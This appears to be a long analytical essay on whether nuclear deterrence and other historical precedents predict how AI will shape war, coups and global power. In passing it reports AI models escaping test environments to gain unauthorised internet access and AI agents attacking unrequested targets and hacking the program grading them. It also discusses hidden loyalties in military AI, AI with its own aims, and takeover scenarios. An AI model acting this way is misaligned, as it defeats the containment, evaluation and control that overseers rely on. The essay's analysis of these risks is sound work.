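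Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals also have the means to sabotage an AI project. Spies can find out what the developers are doing, insiders can tamper with the training data, and hackers can quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If this fails, a rival can openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb the data centres, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. A state that understands this expects to lose its project before completing it, so it has little reason to start. They conclude that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' situation and that no treaty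 is needed.

Most of their proposals for keeping this standoff stable are also modelled on nuclear policy. They propose an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, based on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They would also have states build data centres far from cities, as was done with missile silos. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory, to argue for inspections that would help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. They want the standoff to give states time, and a reason, to accept verification, not to last for decades.

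Despite the similar names, mutual assured destruction threatens a strike in response to an attack, so deterrence has failed if anyone strikes first, whereas under MAIM states enforce the rule by striking first. The closer nuclear precedent is therefore a preventive attack on a weapons programme, and the record of such attacks is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built the bomb. Israeli air strikes did destroy programmes in Iraq and Syria. But India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all succeeded in building nuclear weapons, as two critics of the nuclear analogy point out in a September 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika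 published in Russian. Iraq and Syria also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do.

Failure also costs less under MAIM. Let *p* be the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds, *V* the value of success to the state that tries, and *C* the cost of failure. On average the attempt pays if

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

A failed nuclear first strike means national destruction. If that is twenty times as bad as victory is good, the strike is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds about 95%. A government whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only time and some data centres. If it values dominance at twenty times that loss, the project is worth attempting once its chance of success exceeds about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sabotage must be almost certain to succeed if it is to deter a government that wants dominance badly.

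A threat of wider war would make failure more dangerous, but governments might not believe the threat. Ferguson recalls that Henry Kissinger identified this weakness in American nuclear strategy in 1957, arguing that a threat that risked Armageddon lacked credibility.

MAIM also depends on how abruptly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. If the benefits arrive gradually, the trailing country loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If AI quickly provides a decisive advantage, attacking becomes more attractive because waiting might bring greater damage. Unlike a missile launch, gradual progress gives no obvious moment to strike. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible when both governments expect an abrupt jump and can recognise that it is coming.

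### Do the conditions of nuclear deterrence hold?

Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers depended on each side being able to see the other's main forces, having weapons that would survive an attack, and knowing who had attacked.

During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile sites, and inspectors could take measurements where photographs were not enough. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that AI has no equivalent of these checks. No instrument can determine in advance what harm a model might do, and methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are still immature.

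Large data centres are easy to see, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to reveal the rest. They say a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on the AI projects at most companies. That may be true today, but it is a less safe assumption about a leader in the AI race whose own AI helps guard its secrets. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary could find it essentially impossible to see, from outside, advances made inside a small data centre. Rivals can therefore observe buildings and power lines fairly well but have a poor view of capabilities, which matter most to MAIM.

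The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) states that nuclear deterrence requires both sides to have a second-strike capability, so that devastating retaliation is nearly certain. MAIM similarly requires that the trailing country still be able to wreck the leader's AI project after the leader has done everything possible to protect it. Missiles probably meet this condition for now, but cyberattacks may not, because the leader's AI could find and fix the flaws that hackers exploit. If only missiles would work, the trailing country would have to choose between committing an act of war and accepting defeat.

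AI may also weaken nuclear deterrence itself by making submarines easier to find. Pruet and colleagues describe long-standing efforts to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance caused by a submarine's hull. AI might also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive detectors more practical at sea. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough by early 2026, and Fearon expects countermeasures to preserve deterrence.

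Attribution is comparatively easy with ballistic missiles because a launch reveals where it came from, whereas a sabotaged training run may reveal nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, since training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps hide sabotage, and a hidden attack does little diplomatic damage. But they also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and governments will not learn to fear sabotage that looks like an accident. A government might also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate. Pruet and colleagues include misattribution among the possible effects of AI on crises. In one respect, attribution matters less than it does with missiles, because a government that expects some rival to wreck its project can be deterred without knowing which one.

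The success of nuclear deterrence therefore gives MAIM little support. Rivals would plausibly try to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, because they would have a motive and several means. The prediction that fear of sabotage would keep governments from making such a bid is much weaker, because it depends on near-certain detection. The nuclear powers could detect missile silos that reliably, but nobody can do the same for AI capabilities.

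### What the critics say is different

The general objections to the nuclear analogy are at least two years old. Klyman and Piliero (2024) asked what it captures and misses in *AI and the A-bomb*. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that by September 2026 the analogy had prevailed over more than fifty others and was pervasive in government rhetoric and the press.

One objection, noted above, is that private companies are developing AI, whereas the state ran the Manhattan Project. These companies work partly for profit and move faster than governments can regulate them. But the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the analogy is helpful here, because in both cases single individuals hold enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people may later use to harm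 millions.

Defenders can reply that governments will take charge once they see the stakes. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. A foreign government deciding whether to sabotage a data centre may also care little who owns it. Ownership matters more to forecasts about arms control, since a government cannot easily negotiate over systems it does not control. Ferguson partly concedes this by using a different analogy for the companies, the Mafia families of the 1950s.

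Another criticism, made in the *Foreign Affairs* essay, is that inspectors can track uranium and plutonium far better than the components of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments can track advanced chips as they do uranium, by monitoring shipments and keeping inventories. Hatz reports support for this idea from researchers who study the control of computing hardware, who note that chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. These researchers concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it without repeating the training.

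Controls on materials only partly explain why nuclear weapons did not spread further. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under American pressure, backed by security guarantees, while Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. A forecast that chip controls will hold back AI as uranium controls held back the bomb therefore overstates the effect of uranium controls. For the forecast to hold, the great powers would also have to apply similar pressure, and AI would have to remain expensive.

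Public release is a sharper difference. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay's remark that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to releasing "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Ferguson thinks companies should never have offered such models to the public as cheap chatbots, and he wants the United States and China to create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos. Such a regime would make AI more like nuclear technology, but the proposal does not show that they are alike now. Only nine states have nuclear weapons 81 years after Hiroshima, whereas Anthropic expected others, including uncontrolled actors, to match Mythos within eighteen months.

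AI also has a much wider range of uses than nuclear technology, as Ding and Dafoe stress. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* considers this difference fundamental enough to make the nuclear analogy a conceptually flawed basis for AI policy. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI has broad uses but reply that it can also help people build weapons of mass destruction, which electricity and the printing press could not do in any comparable way. Their reply justifies learning from nuclear history about the most dangerous capabilities, but not expecting governments to treat AI as a whole like fissile material, because restricting AI would cost them growth and tax revenue in a way that restricting plutonium did not.

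The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn abstract fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The essay argues that these incidents are too remote from most people's lives, and have been too harmless so far, to sustain pressure for lasting oversight. Ferguson gives more weight to public opinion. He cites a poll in which 76% of Americans said AI needs regulation, and finds it striking that people are turning against the technology before they have felt most of its effects. However, people can support regulation in a poll without giving anything up for it, and the US government had still chosen light, voluntary oversight when he wrote.

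In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth thinks the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, fits the AI race better than the more stable rivalries in other Cold War models. Kluth also raises a problem for deterrence theory itself. All these models assume that people make the decisions, but AI systems that act for themselves may not share the human wish to avoid a crash. MAIM only partly allows for this, because it treats the loss of control as something that frightens rival governments but still assumes that governments make the moves.

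### How much similarity does the analogy need?

Hatz replies to such objections that many uses of the analogy don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons, a conclusion she draws from her review of the literature. She searched academic databases, preprints and the wider web for works in English that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy, and added others from their reference lists. She excluded works that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. The remaining 43 dealt with the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, or domestic safety regulation.

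Because of this selection, the review would have left out a work that examined the analogy, rejected it and recommended nothing. Its finding that authors get concepts, warnings and policy options from nuclear history therefore describes people who had mostly judged the analogy worth using. This shows that the analogy can be productive, but not how often it misleads.

Of the three uses, supplying concepts requires the least similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. One group in the review combined theories of nuclear arms races and patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Whether this is true of AI depends on the model's assumptions, and the history of nuclear weapons cannot settle the question. Supplying policy options, such as the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, also requires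 little similarity.

Warnings are different because each contains a forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers could not keep their key ideas secret for long, even with equally strict security. Like any analogy, this one holds only if the cause of the earlier outcome recurs, though almost everything else can differ. In this case, a few people must be able to carry the important ideas out of the building, as they could at Los Alamos. If the advantage in AI lay mainly in owning vast numbers of chips, a spy could do less damage.

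By this test, nuclear history suggests that a trailing power will resist arms control until it catches up. Boudreaux, another author in Hatz's review, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy because it would have preserved the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable. Ferguson agrees that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic forces. Yet he urges an agreement with China now, arguing that China has more reason to want one because it is behind. An agreement may be in China's interest, but the Soviet precedent suggests that China will wait.

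The nuclear age is also a single case, as some of the authors Hatz reviewed acknowledge, and nobody can rerun it to see how often it would have ended well. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 92%. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, although the risk of nuclear war over a century would be about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher.

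## The view that AI breaks with every military precedent

The atomic bomb left much about war unchanged. Human scientists still designed new weapons, human officers controlled their use, and no warhead had purposes of its own. Some writers expect AI to change all of this, making the bomb and every other precedent poor guides to what comes next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a wider audience with *Situational Awareness* (2024). Makrehchi calls this possibility a singularity, in which familiar laws, trends and tools of government could quickly become obsolete.

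The reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past wars, arms races and technological changes shared certain features, such as rulers' need for soldiers and the slow pace of human research.
2. Those features limited what happened, and so helped to set the rates at which wars broke out, rivals caught up and governments fell.
3. Transformative AI would remove those features.
4. Rates taken from past cases therefore do not carry over to a world with transformative AI.

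The claim that these features limited the outcomes needs the most support, because novelty alone proves little. Hardly anyone had fought under water before 1914, yet admirals could still learn something from the long record of naval blockades about what submarines could do to an island's trade. The conclusion also discards reassuring rates, such as the absence of nuclear war since 1945, along with alarming ones, so anyone who accepts it still needs a separate argument to show that war or conquest is likely.

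### Four constraints that AI might remove

Until now, people have had to do the research behind every weapon. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in 1945 and its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the atomic bomb did not provide any extra physicists to design the hydrogen bomb. Early computers took over some of the calculation, but people still had to find the design. Aschenbrenner expects AI to do the research. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he thinks many copies of one system could make a decade of AI progress in a year or less. Weapons research would then speed up too.

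Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The size of the speed-up is disputed. Even if he is right, it has so far been limited to software. In a reply, *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard points out that a higher benchmark score does not produce drones. Someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and organise the units that will fly them. The break with the past is therefore clearest for cyberweapons, which are themselves software.

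Rulers have also always depended on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce his orders, officials to administer them and workers to produce the wealth he taxes, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow put tanks on the streets, but special-forces officers refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could make such refusals irrelevant. A head of state could replace his staff with AI systems that obey only him. An insider could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later trusts, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. If so, the success rate of past coups would be a poor guide to future ones, because past plotters all needed human accomplices.

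Amodei similarly worries that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) extends the argument from coups to whole political systems. Industrialisation may have helped democracy spread. If automation makes labour less valuable, people will demand more radical redistribution, and elites will have less reason to accept democracy. He thinks dictatorship will probably become the normal form of government again.

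Dependence on soldiers has restrained foreign policy too. Casualties and conscription turned much of the American public against the war in Vietnam. A government with an army of machines would have less reason to be cautious, so figures on how often democracies start wars might no longer apply. Of the alleged breaks with precedent, this one probably matters most for forecasting war, because it would weaken a cause of restraint and not just change the speed of events.

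It does have a partial precedent, however. Medieval Egypt's sultans bought foreign slave soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because such men had no ties to local families. After the sultan as-Salih Ayyub died in 1249, his Mamluks murdered his heir and took over the country. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* sees the same danger in AI, because people who use it to seize power have to trust it and can't easily also use other humans to keep it under control.

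AI also differs from earlier military technologies in that its skills can be copied. An air force needs years to train a good pilot, and it loses those skills when the pilot dies. A trained AI model is a file, so an army with enough chips could have ten thousand equally skilled analysts almost as soon as it had one. That would end the shortage of skilled people that slowed the electrification of armies. But armed forces already use software, which can also be copied, and its history shows some of the risks. Easy copying helps thieves as well as owners. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals with the help of a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Identical copies also share the same flaws, so an enemy who finds a flaw in one has found it in all of them.

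Finally, AI may act on its own aims. Bostrom argues that this possibility makes America's nuclear monopoly a poor guide. The United States did not use its lead in the late 1940s to take control of the world. He lists aversion to risk, uncertainty about the result, and the difficulty of getting many officials to act together among the reasons a country in that position might hold back. An AI system might have none of these inhibitions, and its copies could share a single goal.

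Amodei thinks the July attack on Hugging Face was an early example. The AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Bombs and battleships have never acted against their owners' wishes, but soldiers and officials have. Mercenaries have robbed their employers, and the East India Company, founded to trade, ended up ruling much of India. If AI has aims of its own, the history of unreliable agents becomes more useful for predicting its effects, and the history of weapons less so.

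### Dominance without war

In the past, a country that wanted to dominate the others usually had to defeat some of them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether AI could instead give one country a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. The essay calls itself speculative, and it sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack to prevent this.

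At present, if two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. The essay argues that this would end once machines could do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to output, so that after *t* years output is

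*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Suppose that one country starts with twice the output of another, and that the larger grows at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%. After forty years the larger economy would be six times the size of the smaller, and after 49 years it would be 51 times the size. With both growing at the same steady rate, it would still be twice the size.

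Trade complicates this, because countries that trade share in one another's growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world traded as a bloc, that bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Forethought thinks this is plausible because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (If American output rose from a third of everyone else's to eight thirds, its share would be 73%.)

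Britain's eightfold rise is a surprising precedent to find here, and not a very good one. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share of world output at about 9% in 1870, so the rise must have started from about 1%. A country that begins with almost nothing can increase its share that much, but this is weak evidence about what a country that already has a quarter can do.

Forethought is most troubled by the objection that rivals would copy the leading country's technology. China and Japan grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technologies invented elsewhere. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier for others to build. Selling AI abroad would also spread the gains, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American AI system might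 teach German workers to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely come from a group of allies that extended today's controls on chip exports.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. That would help protect the AI itself, but it would do less to protect the robots, which a buyer could take apart.

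### Revolutionary technologies

Even if AI breaks with military precedent, we can still learn from history by looking further back. Garfinkel's account of general-purpose technologies gives reason to expect slow change, but he thinks AI could also prove to be a "revolutionary technology" if it replaces human labour in most areas. The closest comparisons would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

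The case for this class of precedents draws on the history of economic growth. In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson divided world economic growth into successive modes, each much faster than the last.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

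Another jump of the same size would make the world economy double every nine to sixteen days. This result depends heavily on the last figure in the table, which comes from Hanson's curve-fitting. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Starting from that figure, jumps of the same size give a doubling time of one to two months. Both results are far outside anything governments plan for, but the method is unreliable because changing the starting figure changes the result several-fold.

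Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, proposes a cause for the acceleration. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth in output per head in the leading economies has been roughly constant for 150 years. AI could restore the loop by letting an economy turn output into more workers again. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

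Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that a model of ever-faster growth has a "strange corollary" when projected into the future. In the previous section's formula, output becomes infinite at a definite date, when *kY*₀*t* reaches 1. That cannot happen, so something must slow growth first, and the model cannot predict when. Garfinkel argued in a separate 2020 paper that estimates of ancient output are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

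Economists who study the recent past find much less reason to expect a break with precedent. IMF (2025) observes that 200 years of new technology have not caused ever-rising unemployment, and ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) finds the same gradual pattern in earlier inventions, the digital industry and AI research itself. Neither finding settles the matter, because earlier machines left people other tasks to move to, and a technology that could do nearly all tasks would not. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it still concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

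The agricultural and industrial revolutions both changed who ruled. Farmers displaced or absorbed hunter-gatherers across most of Europe. According to the historian Daniel Headrick, Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% by 1914, and steamships and quinine helped them move inland. But two cases are very few. Under the statistical assumption that Freitas-Groff uses, two shifts of power in two revolutions give an estimated rate of 2.5/3, or 83%, with a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate is below 43%. Even that calculation assumes that the two revolutions are comparable. Farming arose independently in several regions and spread over thousands of years, before there were any states, while industry began in one country and transformed its rivals within about a century.

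The historical record on war provides little guidance. Nobody can count wars between states before states existed. As industry spread through Europe, the continent went from 1815 to 1914 without a war involving all its great powers, then had two of the most destructive wars in history within thirty years. Someone looking for a base rate could cite either period.

### The dispute over the outside view

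Hanson's figures were part of a long debate in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson took the outside view, which bases predictions on similar past cases. He used the arrivals of farming and industry as his cases, so he took seriously the possibility that the economy could double in weeks. But he doubted that a single AI project would take over the world. He expected the gains to spread because innovations usually come in many small pieces, which firms buy, trade and copy.

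Yudkowsky answered that farmers and factory owners had the same kind of brain, so events that all depended on human intelligence are no guide to what happens when intelligence itself improves. He argued that the outside view works when a new case resembles many old ones in its causes, as a student's next essay resembles the last ten. When the causes have changed, people who use it end up arguing about which cases are similar. The best a forecaster can do then is think through the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence clearly favours one side.

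Hanson responded that theories about new causes are easy to invent, and that people should test them on ordinary cases before applying them to an extraordinary one. This demand is fair but hard for the no-precedent view to meet, because most of its claims concern machines that don't yet exist. Yudkowsky was right, though, that a series of two or three jumps is also a weak test. Taking the outside view doesn't always mean predicting that things will stay normal. Hanson applied it to a long enough history that his forecast was wilder than most of those that people reject as science fiction.

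The term has since caused confusion. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, opens with someone else's claim that we must use the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo calls this "exactly backwards", since past takeoffs would be a good guide to the next if we had seen many of them.

"Outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but Kokotajlo found people using it for at least seven other things, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting any idea that sounds weird. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The original method's good record makes the others seem more credible, including plain intuition. His lists of what people call the outside view and the inside view both include one researcher's model of AI timelines. He recommends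 dropping both terms and naming the method used, such as a reference class, a trend, an analogy or a guess.

This advice would improve most arguments about AI and war. Someone who says that "on the outside view" AI will not upset the balance of power may have counted how often past technologies did, or may just find the idea far-fetched. Only the count deserves the weight given to a base rate. By Kokotajlo's standard, most military precedents for AI are analogies and not reference classes. His objection does not show that the analogies are bad. Nor does it directly support the view that AI has no precedent, since he is still enthusiastic about reference classes where good ones exist.

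### Does the argument prove too much?

Someone who believes that AI is different in kind can dismiss any evidence from the past. They can say that AI will reorganise armies that are slow to adopt technology, and that a superintelligence will find a way around shortages of chips or steel. Evidence from present-day systems cannot refute these claims either, because those systems are not yet superintelligent. People could have used an argument this flexible to show that electricity or the aeroplane would make the lessons of earlier wars irrelevant.

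Those who believe AI breaks with every military precedent can best answer critics by saying which constraint AI removes and what should happen as a result. Critics are right to be suspicious of believers who refuse to name any such test. If AI systems come to do most weapons research but new weapons arrive no faster, either the claim about research is wrong or something other than research was causing the delay. If armies buy large numbers of autonomous drones but still need as many people to maintain and command them, rulers still depend on people. Amodei's warning about the internet includes a date, so it is easier to refute than most claims of novelty, although he says only that a swarm "could" do what he describes.

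A second problem is that removing one constraint leaves others in place. Bauschard accuses Amodei of imagining "a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution", because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats China's AI as a tool that an ordinary state controls. The charge is partly unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. Amodei says there that Chinese projects will risk losing control, and that even if they avoid this, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. But if states do stay in control, they would still have borders, rivals, allies and a need for energy, so much of what historians know about such states would still apply. Amodei himself draws on precedent in his plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, which follows the example of regulators who work inside banks.

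The dangers that proponents of the no-precedent view fear also have many precedents. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay by the economist James Miller, gives historical parallels for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. Cortés had only a small force but defeated the Aztec Empire by recruiting its discontented subjects. Pizarro, with a few hundred men, captured the Inca emperor during a civil war. In 1917 the Bolsheviks seized Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations, and better-supported parties failed to respond in time. Miller also includes Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while feeding false readings to the people monitoring them.

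These cases show that a takeover by a small, capable group is possible. But citing them is hard to reconcile with the claim that history is no guide, because the comparison treats superintelligence as a more extreme version of something familiar. The winners also needed help. Disease had weakened the Incas before Pizarro captured their emperor, and Cortés would have been badly outnumbered without his allies. An AI system that attempted a takeover would probably need human collaborators too, at least at first, and governments could watch for them.

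Miller chose his cases because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often attempts at conquest succeed. When a reader raised this, Miller agreed that *Precedents for the Unprecedented* would have been stronger if it had included successful defences. There are many. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida in search of another rich empire, and four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico alive. Miller uses the European conquest of Africa as an example, but at its height, in 1896, Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa. A defender of the no-precedent view can answer that Narváez got lost and ran out of food, and that a superintelligence would plan better. Perhaps it would, but then the argument depends on what a superintelligence could do, and the story of Cortés adds little to it.

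## The view that forecasts should start from causes and limits, not from past cases

An engineer can tell whether a new kind of lorry can cross a bridge by comparing its weight with the load the bridge can bear, even if she knows of no earlier lorry like it. Some analysts think forecasts about AI and war should work in a similar way. They identify the factors that decide an outcome, such as whether one country can conquer another, and then ask whether AI would change them. On this view, AI could be entirely new and still leave some outcomes unchanged.

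James Fearon makes the fullest argument of this kind in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his 2025 chapter in the Perry World House collection. He concludes that AGI probably would not help a country take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, because people have made revolutionary claims about all of them.

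### Arguments that allow AI any power

Fearon objects to arguments that meet each countermeasure with a new AGI capability. He compares them to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. Suppose someone suggests that AGI could hack into a rival's nuclear command system. An obvious answer is that the rival could disconnect the system from outside networks, but then the first person suggests that AGI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to this, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. Similarly, a rival could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling in small nuclear devices, as traffickers smuggle drugs. The reply is that AGI would detect every one.

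As with some claims of novelty, no evidence can refute the assumption that AGI could do anything physics allows, and the assumption does not support any sensible policy. Fearon points out that if it were true, the only rational response would be to destroy all work on AGI immediately, everywhere. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He therefore suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do, or would struggle to do.

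### What a superintelligence could not do

The laws of physics set the firmest limit on what AGI can do. AGI will not invent faster-than-light travel, for example, though physics still leaves it a great deal of room. Randomness also limits what AGI can predict. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes of attack, AGI cannot know the route before the order goes out, because it lacks the detailed information needed to predict the toss.

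Missing information also limits forecasts of complicated events, such as whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day next year or whether a war will turn nuclear. Fearon adds that AGI might not even give reliable probabilities for military events that have never happened, because it would have to rely on simulations that nobody could check against real results.

Fearon's last limit is the difficulty of coordinating people. This includes Bauschard's point that better AI does not by itself produce drones, but Fearon adds that someone also has to settle thousands of small disputes between people who want different things and withhold information. Some of these problems have no perfect solution. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few modest conditions, however clever its designer.

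This limit is weaker than the others because Arrow's theorem does not rule out methods that are good enough, and an army that replaced people with machines would have fewer people to coordinate. It still has support from people who study how governments use new technology. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that AI discoveries will spread quickly to America's rivals, so the advantage will depend on how fast institutions can put the discoveries to use. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND, a US research organisation, expects the great powers to have trouble turning AI into dominance because they will still depend on others for resources and markets.

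In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper that Fearon draws on, Edward Geist and Alvin Moon use physics and the theory of computation to look for limits on what AI can do. Geist had applied such limits to nuclear war in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, focusing on sensor fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture of where everything is.

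Suppose three sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, and a computer has to work out which reports refer to the same vehicle. There are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, possible ways to match the reports, and with twenty vehicles there are about 6 × 10³⁶. A good program doesn't have to try every match, but nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find the best one quickly in every large case. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. A defender can make the problem bigger by adding decoys, and Geist argues that even a quantum computer might not solve it fast enough.

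However, this limit applies only to finding the best answer every time. Planning the shortest route for a delivery van is also NP-hard, yet software finds good routes every day. A general looking for tanks may also need only a good answer. Geist's argument matters most where one mistake would be disastrous, as in an attack on a rival's nuclear forces.

### Wealth and conquest after 1945

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's population. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that nuclear weapons had removed this requirement, and Fearon considers this change more revolutionary than the size of the explosions. A country with a second-strike capability can destroy an invader's cities even while its own army is losing. Economic strength therefore no longer brings the power to conquer. North Korea has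 less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either. But its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and it would still have them if AGI made the United States many times richer.

To change this, AGI would have to enable either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that disarmed the enemy. Such a strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a hundred targets, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise this to 95%, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each target. A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. Nobody could test the plan under real conditions beforehand.

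Defenders would also respond to any improvement in the attacker's chances. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Andrew Lim suggests that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

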